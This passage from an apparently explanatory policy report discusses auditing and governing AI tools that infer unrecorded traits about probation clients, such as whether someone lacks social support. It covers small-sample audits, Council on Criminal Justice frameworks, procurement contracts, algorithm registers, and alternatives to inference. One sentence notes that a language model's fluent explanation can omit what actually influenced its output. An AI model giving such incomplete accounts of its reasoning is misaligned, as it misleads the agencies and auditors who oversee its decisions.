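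Waiting for more data may not help, since at 50 cases a year the audit would take seven years and the supplier would probably have replaced the model by then. Agencies that use the same tool could pool their cases, but this can hide local problems. Bliss and colleagues report that released defendants with a Public Safety Assessment score of six are twice as likely to be rearrested in San Francisco as in Kentucky or Kansas. They recommend an audit in every jurisdiction that has enough data, and note that California requires an audit of pretrial tools every three years.

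A small agency can learn more from tests that don't require outcome data. It can change the recorded gender in a few hundred files, rerun the model and compare the changes in its output with ordinary variation between runs. It can also interview 50 clients and examine every error, which may reveal a cause even when the sample is too small to estimate an error rate. If these tests show that the model keeps wrongly inferring that single people are isolated, the agency should remove that inference without waiting for 350 cases.

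### What current frameworks would disclose

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Principles for the Use of AI in Criminal Justice* (2025) warns that advanced AI can derive "intimate details about a person from seemingly innocuous data points". It calls for ways for people to understand and contest how AI systems use their information. The council's 2026 framework turns the principles into steps for agencies. An agency first defines its problem and checks that it has the necessary staff and expertise. It then answers six screening questions about the tool, including whether the tool impairs someone's right to contest a decision. A tool that relied on hidden inferences could fail this screening.

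A tool that passes gets separate ratings for risk and opportunity. FLAME would count as a substantial risk because it processes sensitive data and could affect access to programmes. Its opportunity rating would depend heavily on evidence from pilots or independent research, and so far its developers have tested it only on past records. An assessment team could therefore reasonably put FLAME in the category "generally avoid". Good results from an independent pilot might move it to "careful implementation", which requires a human rights impact assessment, independent validation and a formal comparison with options that don't use AI.

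Procurement rules can give an agency information that a supplier would not volunteer. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F* (2026) recommends contracts that require test results, known limitations, documentation of how a system works and access for auditors. It also recommends requiring suppliers of complex systems to be able to explain individual cases. This last requirement gives limited assurance, because a language model can write a fluent explanation that leaves out what influenced its output.

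McClory-Tiarks and colleagues propose a mandatory AI checklist for probation in England and Wales, adapted from one that the National Police Chiefs' Council produced in 2025. The Probation Service would complete the checklist before adopting a tool, publish the completed checklist, and withdraw the tool if harm emerged. Several governments, including those of the UK and the Netherlands, run public registers of algorithms. Registers address the limited shared understanding of where criminal justice agencies deploy AI tools, a gap described in RAND's *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (2026). But an entry might describe a tool as predicting programme completion without mentioning that the tool infers whether people have friends.

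Bliss and colleagues set the strictest standard, under which defendants, judges and policymakers should know what data a system uses, where the data come from and how much weight each factor has. The standard would exclude systems with proprietary workings from pretrial detention, sentencing, parole and prison classification, and the same principle extends to probation. FLAME's version of GPT-3.5 would fail this test. An openly published language model might fail too, because people can't understand from its billions of coefficients how it reaches a conclusion.

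| Instrument | Status | Would it disclose "lacks social support"? |
|---|---|---|
| Council on Criminal Justice framework | Voluntary | Probably, to a person who receives meaningful information about AI use in their case |
| Council on Criminal Justice procurement guide | Voluntary | To the agency and its auditors, if the contract requires enough detail |
| McClory-Tiarks and colleagues' checklist | Proposed | Only if it includes a question about inferred features |
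| Public algorithm register | Varies by country | Only if the entry lists inputs that the system creates itself |
| Bliss and colleagues' standard | Proposed | Yes, including its source and weight |

An agency could make any of these instruments more useful by adding the question "Which facts about a person does the system infer that no one has recorded?"

There is little evidence about how well the frameworks work. The Council on Criminal Justice has published three case studies, including one on AI classification in state prisons, but they apply its framework to hypothetical uses (*Artificial Intelligence* page). Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Criminal Justice*, warn that even well-intentioned people cannot reliably apply emerging standards while the technology changes so fast, and that oversight could become uneven and superficial. A small probation office may have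 nobody who can judge a supplier's validation report. Shared reviewers would probably help such an office more than another checklist, but the council leaves open whether states or professional associations should provide them.

### The case for doing without inferred features

A caseworker who wants to know whether a man has support can ask him who he would call in an emergency. He can explain his answer, and the agency can record that instead of a guess. Five minutes of extra questions for each of 1,000 new clients would take about 83 hours, far less time than the 2,350 interviews in the group audit would take.

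People may hide drug use or mental illness if the answer could lead to closer supervision. This is a serious problem with asking them directly, but a language model that reads the same file has no special access to what they are hiding. Keeping the answers out of supervision decisions, as Bliss and colleagues recommend, would give people less reason to lie. A better argument for inference is that nobody can go back and interview thousands of people from past cases, so it may be the only way to study them. That supports using inferred features in research with corrected estimates, but gives little support to using them in decisions about someone who can be interviewed. A large agency could also spread the cost of one audit over many thousands of clients, although it would have to repeat the audit when the model changed.

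One safeguard is to limit a language model to extracting details such as missed appointments, job changes and treatment dates from case notes, and to have an officer interpret them. Unlike FLAME's inferences, these details would be easy to check and would add new evidence to the prediction.

Limiting the model to extraction leaves officers to draw their own conclusions, perhaps inconsistently and without recording them. Extraction also repeats any errors in the notes, and it can be hard to distinguish from inference. "Missed two appointments" is extraction and "disengaged" is inference, but "reluctant to attend" could be either, depending on what the officer wrote. An agency can manage these problems by requiring officers to record their reasons and by excluding any label on which two readers of the same note often disagree.

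A much more drastic option is to stop predicting individual outcomes, which would remove the downstream model as well. The Partnership on AI has documented serious shortcomings in American risk assessment tools, particularly in pretrial detention. Even tools with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70, when comparing someone who has the predicted outcome with someone who does not, rank the wrong person as riskier about a third of the time. Zhang and Coston cite the argument that developers bear the burden of justifying systems that use predictions about people to make decisions about them. An agency could instead base supervision on the offence and on how the person behaves in the programme, offer services to anyone who wants them, and use predictions only to plan staffing.

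Its defenders have reasonable arguments for keeping some kind of risk tool, but these are much weaker as arguments for inferred features. They can answer that officers will keep making predictions in their heads, and that structured tools have generally outperformed unaided judgement. Agencies also have to allocate scarce treatment places. Jesse Rothman, then director of the council's AI task force, warned that hesitation about AI can lead to "the perfect being the enemy of the good", as reported in Route Fifty's *AI framework aims to help criminal justice agencies adopt the tech responsibly* (2026). However, an agency can use a short published formula and ask its clients what help they need, without having a language model guess whether they have friends.
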